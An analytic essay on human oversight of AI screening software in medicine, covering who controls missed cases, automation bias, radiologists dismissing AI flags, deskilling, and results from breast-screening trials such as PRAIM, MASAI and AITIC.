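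The clinician who receives the software's flags can correct a miss, but only with information the software lacks, and only if they also see the unflagged patients. Suppose the nurse asks everyone about their sight, and 4 of the 10 people with missed disease report blurring, as do 200 of the healthy unflagged people. Referring these 204 patients would recover 4 cases.

Specialists have the most meaningful control over recommendations for flagged patients. They can examine the patient, order the reference standard, reject the flag and take responsibility for the diagnosis. They can reverse any false alarm the software raises, but they never see the patients it misses. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting cases as a possible aid to oversight, since a reviewer with fewer cases can study each one more closely. In a gatekeeper pathway, however, the software that needs oversight also selects the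 cases.

This one-sided view can distort what specialists ask for. With the lower cut-off in the earlier example, the software flagged 1,980 healthy people and missed 5 sick ones. A specialist clinic would notice the false alarms every day and might reasonably press the programme to raise the cut-off. That would halve the false alarms to 990, a real improvement for the clinic, but it would also double the missed cases to 10, which the clinic could not detect from its own work.

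The patient decides whether to attend the follow-up appointment, so a flag cannot lead to a diagnosis without her cooperation, but her control is still limited. Yu argues that a right to refuse AI is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative, and a woman whose clinic offers only AI screening must choose between that and no screening. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, distinguish between having a say in how a system is set up, being able to contest its results, and having a practical way to opt out. A patient may have one of these without the others. For example, someone who declines an AI tool during a consultation may still be in a referral queue that AI manages.

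An unflagged patient could in principle contest her result and ask for an examination. But she would need to know that software had produced the result and have some reason to doubt it, and an all-clear usually removes any such reason. It also makes little sense to hold her answerable for a miss, since she bears the consequences but owes nobody an explanation.

Of those who might exercise control, only the programme that sets the threshold can directly change the number of missed cases, by moving that threshold. It has time to consider the change and usually has the authority to make it. But it cannot tell which people a lower threshold has helped, or find those whose disease the software still misses. What it knows about missed cases also depends on whether it has tried to measure them.

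Answerability may fail here too. Liu and Liu use the term "unclaimed decision" for an important choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying in public. A regulator may have cleared the device, a hospital committee may have approved its purchase and clinicians may use it competently, without anyone having explained why the programme accepts 10 misses rather than 990 more false alarms. The programme might simply have kept the cut-off the developer chose.

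| Candidate | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who receives the flag | Whether a patient in the room gets a referral | The software's reading or the cut-off |
| Specialist who diagnoses | The outcome of any flag, including every false alarm | Anything for people who never arrive |
| Patient | Whether she attends, and sometimes whether anyone looks again | How the software treats everyone else, or what alternatives exist |
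| Programme that sets the threshold | The rates of misses and false alarms | The result of any particular person |

The specialist has meaningful control over false alarms by any of these accounts. Control over the 10 misses is divided. The screening programme can change how many people are missed, but it doesn't know who they are. In some pathways, a clinician could help a particular person but has little reason to suspect anything, and in an autonomous rule-out there is no such clinician.

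### The case for a clinician in every decision

One response is to insist that a clinician decide every case, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues give a strong argument for something close to this. They argue that after software produces a probability, someone still has to judge what is right for the patient. For example, even a correct flag may be a poor reason to biopsy a very frail woman whose tumour would probably never cause her problems. They accept that clinicians have a duty to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors, but not that they have a duty to defer to it. They also think patients need someone they can trust who can respond to them as people. If clinicians don't really make the decision, they are still blamed for the outcome despite having lost the power to decide it. The paper borrows the phrase "responsibility choreography" for this arrangement.

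This seems right about flagged patients, but the argument depends on an encounter between clinician and patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues write that no one outside that encounter can judge whether using the system is appropriate for the patient, and many unflagged people have no such encounter. Their rule that the radiologist must keep the authority to read an image has little effect if nobody opens the image. Applying the principle consistently would require a clinician to look at all 10,000 cases.

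That would be expensive and might protect patients less than expected. Reading the 8,920 unflagged examinations at one minute each would take about 149 hours, and about one in 900 would contain a case the software missed. The reader would have authority over every result but might struggle to stay attentive, like the person watching the driverless vehicles. Where eye specialists are scarce, requiring one to decide every case could also leave people with diabetes who cannot get an appointment unscreened.

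The argument has more force in breast screening, where rule-out would remove a human decision that programmes already provide.

### The case for controlling the programme

The opposite response is that people can control a screening system without looking at individual cases, if they measure its error rates and act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss screening, but their work gives this view good philosophical support. They describe a dispute over autonomous weapons. Asaro, a critic of these weapons, argues that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders keep control if they follow a proper procedure when deciding where and how to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a system without being close to it in time or space. They add that people can improve control by changing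 a system's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. A screening programme could similarly restrict its software to the ages, cameras and image quality on which researchers have tested it.

Ben Green, a critic of human oversight, thinks that decisions needing little human discretion can be left mainly to an algorithm if it has proved trustworthy for the task. In a 2021 article on government algorithms, he writes that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Deciding whether a retina shows signs of disease is arguably closer to this kind of decision than sentencing a defendant is. Changing the algorithm's threshold once can also prevent more missed cases, and more predictably, than asking hundreds of nurses to be vigilant.

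The condition that somebody measures the error rates is hard to meet. As the earlier sampling example showed, a small sample of unflagged people can easily contain none of the missed cases. An overall figure can also hide poor performance in one group. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people with the disease belong to a minority. If the software finds 74 of the other 80 and 16 of these 20, its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it misses 7.5% of cases in the majority and 20% in the minority.

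Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also do not fully accept Roorda's conclusion. An official duty to assess a weapon does not give a commander the ability to do so, and they doubt that existing procedures are sufficient. Similarly, a programme director can sign off a threshold without understanding the evidence behind it. Liu and Liu would add that good measurement doesn't settle how many misses are tolerable. They want the people affected to have a say before the conditions are set, and someone outside the team running the system to be able to trigger a review.

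Even a well-run programme can tell a patient whose cancer it missed only that it knew its miss rate and judged it acceptable, not that anyone considered her case. Screening programmes already give that answer for ordinary tests, so this isn't an objection specific to AI, but patients may find the answer harder to accept where a radiologist used to look at the images.

### The case against the human checkpoint

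A third group of critics doubts that a human checkpoint is as effective a safeguard as it appears. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, others require that a human keep discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that most research shows that people are bad at all the tasks these policies assign them. How far this holds for clinicians is a separate question with its own evidence. Because people do these tasks badly, he argues, the policies reassure the public about flawed systems and shift blame from the leaders who adopted those systems to the staff who operate them.

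Green's best example of using human review to reassure critics is the Austrian employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. The agency praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when people criticised it, the agency described it as merely a "second opinion" that a human would review.

Green's criticism of a Wisconsin court applies almost directly to the claim that "the AI only recommends". The court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them. A clinic likewise cannot claim both that its software finds more disease and that its clinicians would have made every referral without it.

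In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that in some automated systems the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They needed to know the water level but had no direct indicator of it, and managers had ignored problems with clogged filters for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed it mainly on human error.

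A family doctor could end up in the same position. If the software clears a patient who later turns out to have the disease, she may blame the doctor who gave her the result, even though the doctor had no way to check it.

Elish, however, limits her idea to public perceptions of blame, chiefly in the United States, and does not apply it to legal liability. Nor does every system have a crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Missed disease also tends to emerge slowly, so there may be time to blame the right people. A doctor who dismissed a correct flag would be much easier to identify.

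The main reply to Green is that a specialist who receives a flag can gather new evidence, whereas people in most of his examples judge an algorithm's output with little new information of their own. The specialist can order a biopsy or a culture, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the software was. This check makes people safer because it can spare hundreds of healthy people a wrong diagnosis. Sterz and colleagues also read the research on oversight as mixed, and cite cases in which human operators caught a system's errors.

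But the reply covers only flagged people. The specialists guard against false alarms, but they don't see the results of people who aren't flagged. A programme that cites them as proof that humans control the whole system therefore offers much the kind of false security that Green describes. Green would keep human overseers, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that they can do what it expects of them, and then to obtain public approval. To meet that standard for the 8,920 unflagged people, a screening programme would need evidence from examining at least some of them.

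## Do clinicians correct the AI when it is wrong?

A clinician can override the AI's recommendation by dismissing a flag or by following up someone the AI did not flag. Overrides protect patients only if clinicians make them mostly when the AI is wrong. Clinicians may instead accept the AI's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. They may also dismiss output that was right.

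Most of the useful evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists still read the images and researchers can compare their decisions with the software's. The largest study is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It ran in Germany's national programme from July 2021 to February 2023, with 119 radiologists reading mammograms at 12 sites. The analysis covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69.

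### Alerts in the German programme

In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. During PRAIM, each radiologist could use the ordinary viewing software or a viewer with AI made by Vara, a Berlin company. At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 women, who formed the AI group. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

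The viewer used the AI's results to tag more than half of all examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. The viewer hid the AI's result for the 1.5% of examinations rated highly suspicious until the radiologist had given an opinion. If the radiologist called such an examination normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked and a prompt to take a second look.

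The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, and an alert appeared in 2,233 of them.

| What happened to the alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Radiologist saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 (48%) |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Woman had breast cancer | 204 |

These radiologists judged the software's alerts for themselves. They rejected just over half, and only half of those they accepted led to a recall. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

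Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be slightly overstated, since for many women only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other might have flagged the mammogram anyway. In 61 of the 204 cases, the abnormal cells were still confined to the milk ducts, and some of those cases would never have harmed the woman.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of these women had cancer. A rejected alert led to no further test unless the other radiologist was suspicious, so this is another case of verification bias. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they planned to check after two to three years by looking for cancers that appeared later.

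If cancer were as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones (19%), radiologists would have dismissed about 219 cancers, more than they found after an alert. The true number is almost certainly lower, because they presumably rejected the least convincing alerts. If the rate were 1%, they would have dismissed about 12 cancers, and 99% of their rejections would have been correct.

### Examinations tagged "normal"

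Radiologists also overrode the AI when it tagged examinations as "normal". In the AI group, they sent 8,032 of these examinations to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 of the women. Of the women recalled, 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer. There were about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three for the accepted alerts.

The software also calculated tags for the control group, so we can compare how radiologists handled similar examinations in the ordinary viewer.

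| Per 10,000 examinations that the AI tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference | 519 | 509 |
| Recalled | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsied | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists sent almost the same share of these examinations to a conference in both groups, so the tag does not seem to have made them reluctant to disagree. But they found fewer cancers in the AI group, 20 compared with the roughly 36 they would have found at the control group's rate.

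The gap might mean that the tag made radiologists less attentive, but the evidence is weak. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference. Radiologists who noticed something odd may also have switched to the ordinary viewer, which had better tools for examining suspicious images, and this would have moved some cancers into the control group.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those with no AI result on display, and 99 seconds for those the AI had rated highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues think the software helped radiologists allocate their time better. That is plausible, but images that are clearly normal are also quicker to read without a tag. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the tag.

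Radiologists' attention might lapse when they read the "normal" examinations. The viewer could list only these examinations, so that a radiologist could read them quickly one after another. Radiologists found one cancer in about every 7,700 of them. At the mean reading time of 39 seconds, one person would have to read for about 84 hours to find each cancer.

### What if nobody read the "normal" examinations?

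Because radiologists found so few cancers in these examinations, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had ruled out cancer without a human reading them.

| Compared with double reading without AI | Radiologists read everything | Nobody reads "normal" examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 17.6% more | 16.7% more |
| Women recalled | 2.5% fewer | 15.0% fewer |
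| Examinations for radiologists to read | No direct estimate | 56.7% fewer |

*PRAIM*, an article about the study by the company Vara, calls this "a practical path forward" for programmes short of radiologists. The figures reasonably support that view. The AI group would have had 20 fewer cancers detected, but 1,885 women would have avoided a recall that found no cancer.

However, the calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found during the study, so it leaves out any that the AI and both radiologists missed. If the tag did make radiologists less attentive, the scenario also underestimates what careful reading would add, because it compares no reading with hurried reading.

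It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before. Without the "normal" examinations, the share of women on the AI group's reading list with a detectable cancer would rise from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000. An experiment described below suggests that radiologists read differently when cancer is more common.

### The limits of PRAIM

Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Some radiologists chose after seeing the AI's tag, reading the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switching to the ordinary one for the rest. The control group therefore had a disproportionate number of difficult cases, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis.

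They corrected for this by weighting the examinations, which changed the results considerably. An examination got the most weight if it was about equally likely to end up in either group, given its tag and the radiologists who read it.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, simple count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, simple count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
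| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

There were more recalls with AI in the simple counts, but slightly fewer after weighting. The researchers tested their method in several ways, including on a comparison where AI could have had no effect, and correctly found almost no difference there. This is reassuring, but weighting can correct only for the causes of bias that the researchers knew about. A randomised trial, such as the Swedish MASAI trial that Gommers and colleagues reported on, avoids this problem.

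Vara, which makes the software, was also closely involved in the study. It monitored the AI's output while the study ran. The second-named author, Stefan Bunk, is Vara's chief technology officer and cofounder, according to Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study*. However, the researchers have published their anonymised data, so others can check the analysis.

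The figures on alerts are less vulnerable to these problems than the claim that AI raised cancer detection, because they are counts of what radiologists did when they saw an alert and do not depend on the weighting.

### Following the AI into error

PRAIM cannot show how often a wrong AI result changed a radiologist's mind. For that, researchers need cases with known answers.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions from a fictitious AI system, and made some suggestions wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

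*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a commercial AI product and 758 old screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital. Half came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the double reading, first without the AI and then, after a six-week break, with its score and marks on the screen.

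With the AI, the radiologists' sensitivity when flagging mammograms fell from 84% to 78%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. After they discussed the flagged cases, sensitivity was still lower with the AI (75%) than without it (81%). With the AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it.

Nearly all the changes went one way. Across both reading positions, radiologists dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one only 6 times. They were right to drop 111 of the 168 suspicions, but in the other 57 cases the woman had cancer. (Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since the radiologists never did a second reading without the AI.)

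The experiment does not show that AI support makes radiologists miss more cancers in ordinary screening, because half of the women in it had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in most screening programmes. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not tell the radiologists this, but think the radiologists gradually sensed it and became more willing to flag. The AI's cut-off was set for ordinary screening, so using it moved them back towards flagging more cautiously. Even with the AI, they found more of the cancers than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%.

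The high share of cancers in the experiment also distorts the trade-off. With AI support, radiologists made 23 fewer correct flags and 69 fewer false ones, so three false flags were avoided for each correct flag lost. If the same changes in sensitivity and specificity applied to 10,000 women, 100 of them with cancer, there would be 6 fewer correct flags and about 1,800 fewer false ones, or roughly 300 false flags avoided for each correct flag lost. Many programmes might accept that. But the changes in sensitivity and specificity would probably differ too, because radiologists who expect very few cancers would judge images differently even without AI.

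The experiment does show that radiologists sometimes give up a correct suspicion because the software did not flag it. The same thing happened outside screening, in a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, an inherited condition that makes bones fragile. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images, first alone and then with AI. The AI marked none of the three fractures in one image, and some radiologists withdrew fractures they had correctly identified. Across all the images, the radiologists found 79.9% of individual fractures without the AI and 77.1% with it.

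Yet the AI also made the radiologists more accurate overall. On average, they judged 83.4% of examinations correctly without the AI and 90.7% with it, although the AI alone was right on only 74.8%. When radiologists changed their reading of an image, about three-quarters of the changes were towards the AI's answer, and 83% of those were correct. Pauling and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fewer false alarms. Agreeing with an AI may therefore be sensible even when it is the less accurate reader, provided that it makes different mistakes, so agreement alone does not show automation bias.

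Often the human and the AI make the same mistake. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study in which the AI acted as first reader, the human second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had flagged 13 of these cases, but the second readers dismissed the flags, and in the other 32 the AI had missed the cancer too. We can't tell whether the AI's negative result influenced the second readers or whether those cancers were hard to see, but either way, a second reader offers little protection if they miss the same cancers as the first.

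### Dismissing correct flags

The opposite error has had less attention, but the evidence for it is now at least as good. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI independently read mammograms from 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared what happened to flags from different readers in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*.

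| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single colleague as one flagged only by the AI. Yet the women they recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on a single colleague's flag. The radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI. When two radiologists raised a flag and the AI did not, only 9 of the 360 women recalled had cancer (third row).

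This does not prove that they should have recalled more women on the AI's flags. The 86 they chose were presumably the most suspicious, and the other 1,800 may have included few cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers noted mistrust may not explain the dismissals, since mammograms that only the AI flags may show signs less obvious to a radiologist. They planned to check the dismissed cases later for interval cancers.

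A smaller German study gives some reason for caution. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a different AI product to ordinary double reading of 15,356 mammograms. The AI's extra flags led to 861 more cases at the consensus conference, 149 more recalls and 10 more cancers detected.

| Flags from the AI only | ScreenTrustCAD | Lehnen and colleagues |
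|---|---|---|
| Share recalled | 4.6% | 17.3% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22% | 6.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 flags | 10 | 12 |

The German radiologists recalled almost four times as large a share of these women but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the two products and populations were similar, this would suggest that the Swedish radiologists missed few cancers by being more sceptical. But the products and populations may differ, and both cancer counts are small. Even so, a low recall rate after AI flags does not by itself show that radiologists are wrongly dismissing the flags.

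Researchers can answer the question more directly with old mammograms, because long follow-up has already shown which women later developed cancer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used records from 50,000 women at two London centres and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to settle the cases that needed arbitration.

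The readers overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers. Another 28 appeared between screens, and 52 appeared at the next round, about three years later. The readers also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, about 25 for every correct recall they overruled.

Overall, the pathway with AI was about as accurate as two human readers, but arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancer early. Before arbitration, the pathway with AI picked up 32.4% of interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Afterwards, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. Warren and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, conclude that the AI did not lead to earlier detection once humans had settled the disagreements.

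*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with software that looks for bleeding. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If radiologists trust the AI only when it agrees with them, it can't correct many of their mistakes.

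Only four of the 65 respondents said that they looked less carefully at a scan after a negative AI result. Others may have done so without noticing, or may not have wanted to admit it. The patients were also not healthy people attending for screening. Still, the survey results fit the pattern in ScreenTrustCAD better than they fit the idea that doctors generally defer to machines.

### Loss of skill

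A clinician who has used AI for years may also become worse at the work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

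The drop was large for three months, and the doctors were experienced. The obvious explanation is that they had come to rely on the marks, though critics pointed out that the study was observational and that other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first period. Reliance on AI, workload and a change in patients could each be part of the explanation for that too.

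The study is best read as a warning that needs further testing. One useful design would have some doctors use AI and others work without it, then compare the two groups when neither has it. PRAIM cannot provide this test for mammography because it took place while radiologists were still learning to use the software, and Eisemann and colleagues note that the radiologists' behaviour may change with experience.

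Loss of skill would matter most for unflagged people, because a doctor can correct a miss only by noticing the disease without help.

### When is correction more likely?

Whether clinicians correct the AI depends largely on what they see and when. In PRAIM, radiologists gave their opinion before any alert appeared, and they accepted some alerts and rejected others. In the 758-mammogram experiment, the AI's score was on the screen from the start of the second reading, and readers who changed their assessment overwhelmingly dropped a suspicion rather than adding one. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of timing, but people plausibly find it easier to assess advice after forming their own view. PRAIM did not withhold its "normal" tags until radiologists had given their opinion.

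Clinicians are also more likely to correct the AI when the signs of disease are clear. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that radiologists seldom dropped a suspicion when they had rated the lesion as probably malignant or had seen three or more different signs of cancer. They deferred to the AI mostly on borderline findings and on subtle signs such as a distortion in the tissue. A second opinion is also most useful in these cases, so neither always ignoring the AI nor always following it is safe.

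A precise and correct explanation for a flag probably makes clinicians more willing to accept it. In 84 of the 93 cancers that Warren and colleagues' readers dismissed, the researchers knew where the tumour was or would later appear. The AI had marked only the right place in 24 of these cases, marked the right place along with others in 20, and missed the right place in 36. In the other four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI located only one. Readers who checked the wrong part of the breast and found nothing there were acting reasonably, even though the woman had cancer or later developed it.

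Information that the AI lacks can help clinicians correct it, but it can also mislead them. Readers in the London study could often compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. Earlier images were available for 75% of the cancers that readers wrongly dismissed, compared with about half of all the AI cases that went to arbitration. A growth that hasn't visibly changed since the last screen may wrongly reassure the reader.

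Frequent false alarms make clinicians less willing to act on a flag. Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed radiologists, and fewer than one in five thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. False flags usually outnumber correct ones in screening as well, so clinicians there may become too sceptical. But about a third of the surveyed radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI, which could make them more likely to defer to it.

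Feedback might help readers find the right balance, and Warren and colleagues suggest showing them how the AI's past predictions turned out. A programme can do this within weeks for flags that lead to a biopsy. A reader who wrongly dismisses a flag, or who passes a cancer that the AI tagged as normal, may not find out for years, if at all. In the second case, the reader had no alert or mark to check, and almost every similar case they had seen really was normal.

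## Who checks the people the AI does not flag?

A radiologist who reads images that the AI tagged as normal may still miss a cancer, but for some unflagged people, no radiologist looks at the images at all. This table orders the main arrangements by how much human reading a low-risk result still receives.

| Human reading of a low-risk result | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Two readers | Programmes in which the AI can only add an examination, as in the GEMINI study |
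| One reader | The Swedish MASAI trial and the UK's EDITH trial |
| A random sample | Audits |
| None | The Spanish AITIC trial, and autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy |

Having two readers check every examination the AI does not flag is the most cautious choice, and ScreenTrustMRI offered an MRI scan to some women whom both readers had cleared. Reading only a sample mainly helps estimate how many cancers the AI misses, since radiologists who read one in ten low-risk examinations would find only about a tenth of the cancers in that group. The main dispute is over whether to reduce the number of readers from two to one, and then to none.

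### One reader: MASAI

In the MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026.

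| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI arrangement would result in more interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to call it "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the arrangement met the criterion.

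The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. If there are 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women after double reading, the results are consistent with anything from about 62 fewer to about 32 more with AI.

Many press accounts nevertheless presented the ratio of 0.88 as an established 12% reduction. AusDoc put it in a headline, and Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* also described it as a reduction. If the AI arrangement made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. AusDoc adds that there were 27% fewer interval cancers of the "non-luminal A" types, which tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59), and 21% fewer large ones (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as descriptions.

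The improvement in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, and that the groups had about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. So the AI group had nearly 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers apparently would not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Some would have been found at that screen, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused trouble, but harmless findings are less likely to explain the whole gain, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones (abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue).

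MASAI is good evidence that a programme can replace universal double reading with its combination of AI support and single reading of low-risk mammograms. It is weaker evidence that single reading is enough for the low-risk mammograms. Single reading may have missed a few more cancers among them, and the overall rates would look the same if AI support found more among the rest.

### What interval cancers can show

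Researchers can use interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, to measure misses among unflagged women without doing biopsies on healthy ones. In a randomised trial, both groups have the same follow-up, so verification bias doesn't favour either. Interval cancers are also usually found through symptoms, so few are the harmless kind that inflates detection rates.

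Randomisation should spread tumours that began after the screen evenly between the groups, but these tumours still dilute any difference in missed cancers. If half of all interval cancers were new tumours, a 36% rise in missed cancers would appear as an 18% rise in interval cancers, the largest rise that MASAI could not exclude.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next scheduled one, are rare and slow to appear. The MASAI trial recorded about 175 among more than 100,000 women. At the control group's rate, a programme that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18, and chance alone would commonly move that number up or down by about four. A modest decline in the software's accuracy would therefore be very hard to distinguish from an unlucky year. The final MASAI results came more than three years after the last woman joined, and by then a hospital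 may well have moved to a newer version of its software.

Slow-growing cancers may not appear until the next screen, so they are not counted as interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months after mammograms at five NHS screening services, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. It reports a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first human reader and 54.1% for Google's AI. These figures are much lower than MASAI's, but they are not directly comparable because the longer follow-up counts many more cancers as missed. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the original mammogram.

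### No reader: AITIC

The AITIC trial in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain, tested what happens if nobody reads the mammograms that the AI rates as low-risk. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 31,301 women.

The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. As OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains, examinations with scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist's review. Two radiologists read the others with AI support. In parallel, every examination went through ordinary double reading without AI.

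| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' reading by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, well over the 5% limit the researchers had set, so it failed the non-inferiority test on recalls. (Allegretto wrote in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it had passed.) About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones.

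MASAI can compare only groups, because no woman in it had both kinds of reading. In AITIC, every woman had both, so the researchers could see which cancers each strategy would have missed.

| Strategy that found the cancer | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Both | 174 |
| AI strategy only | 54 |
| Double reading only | 24 |

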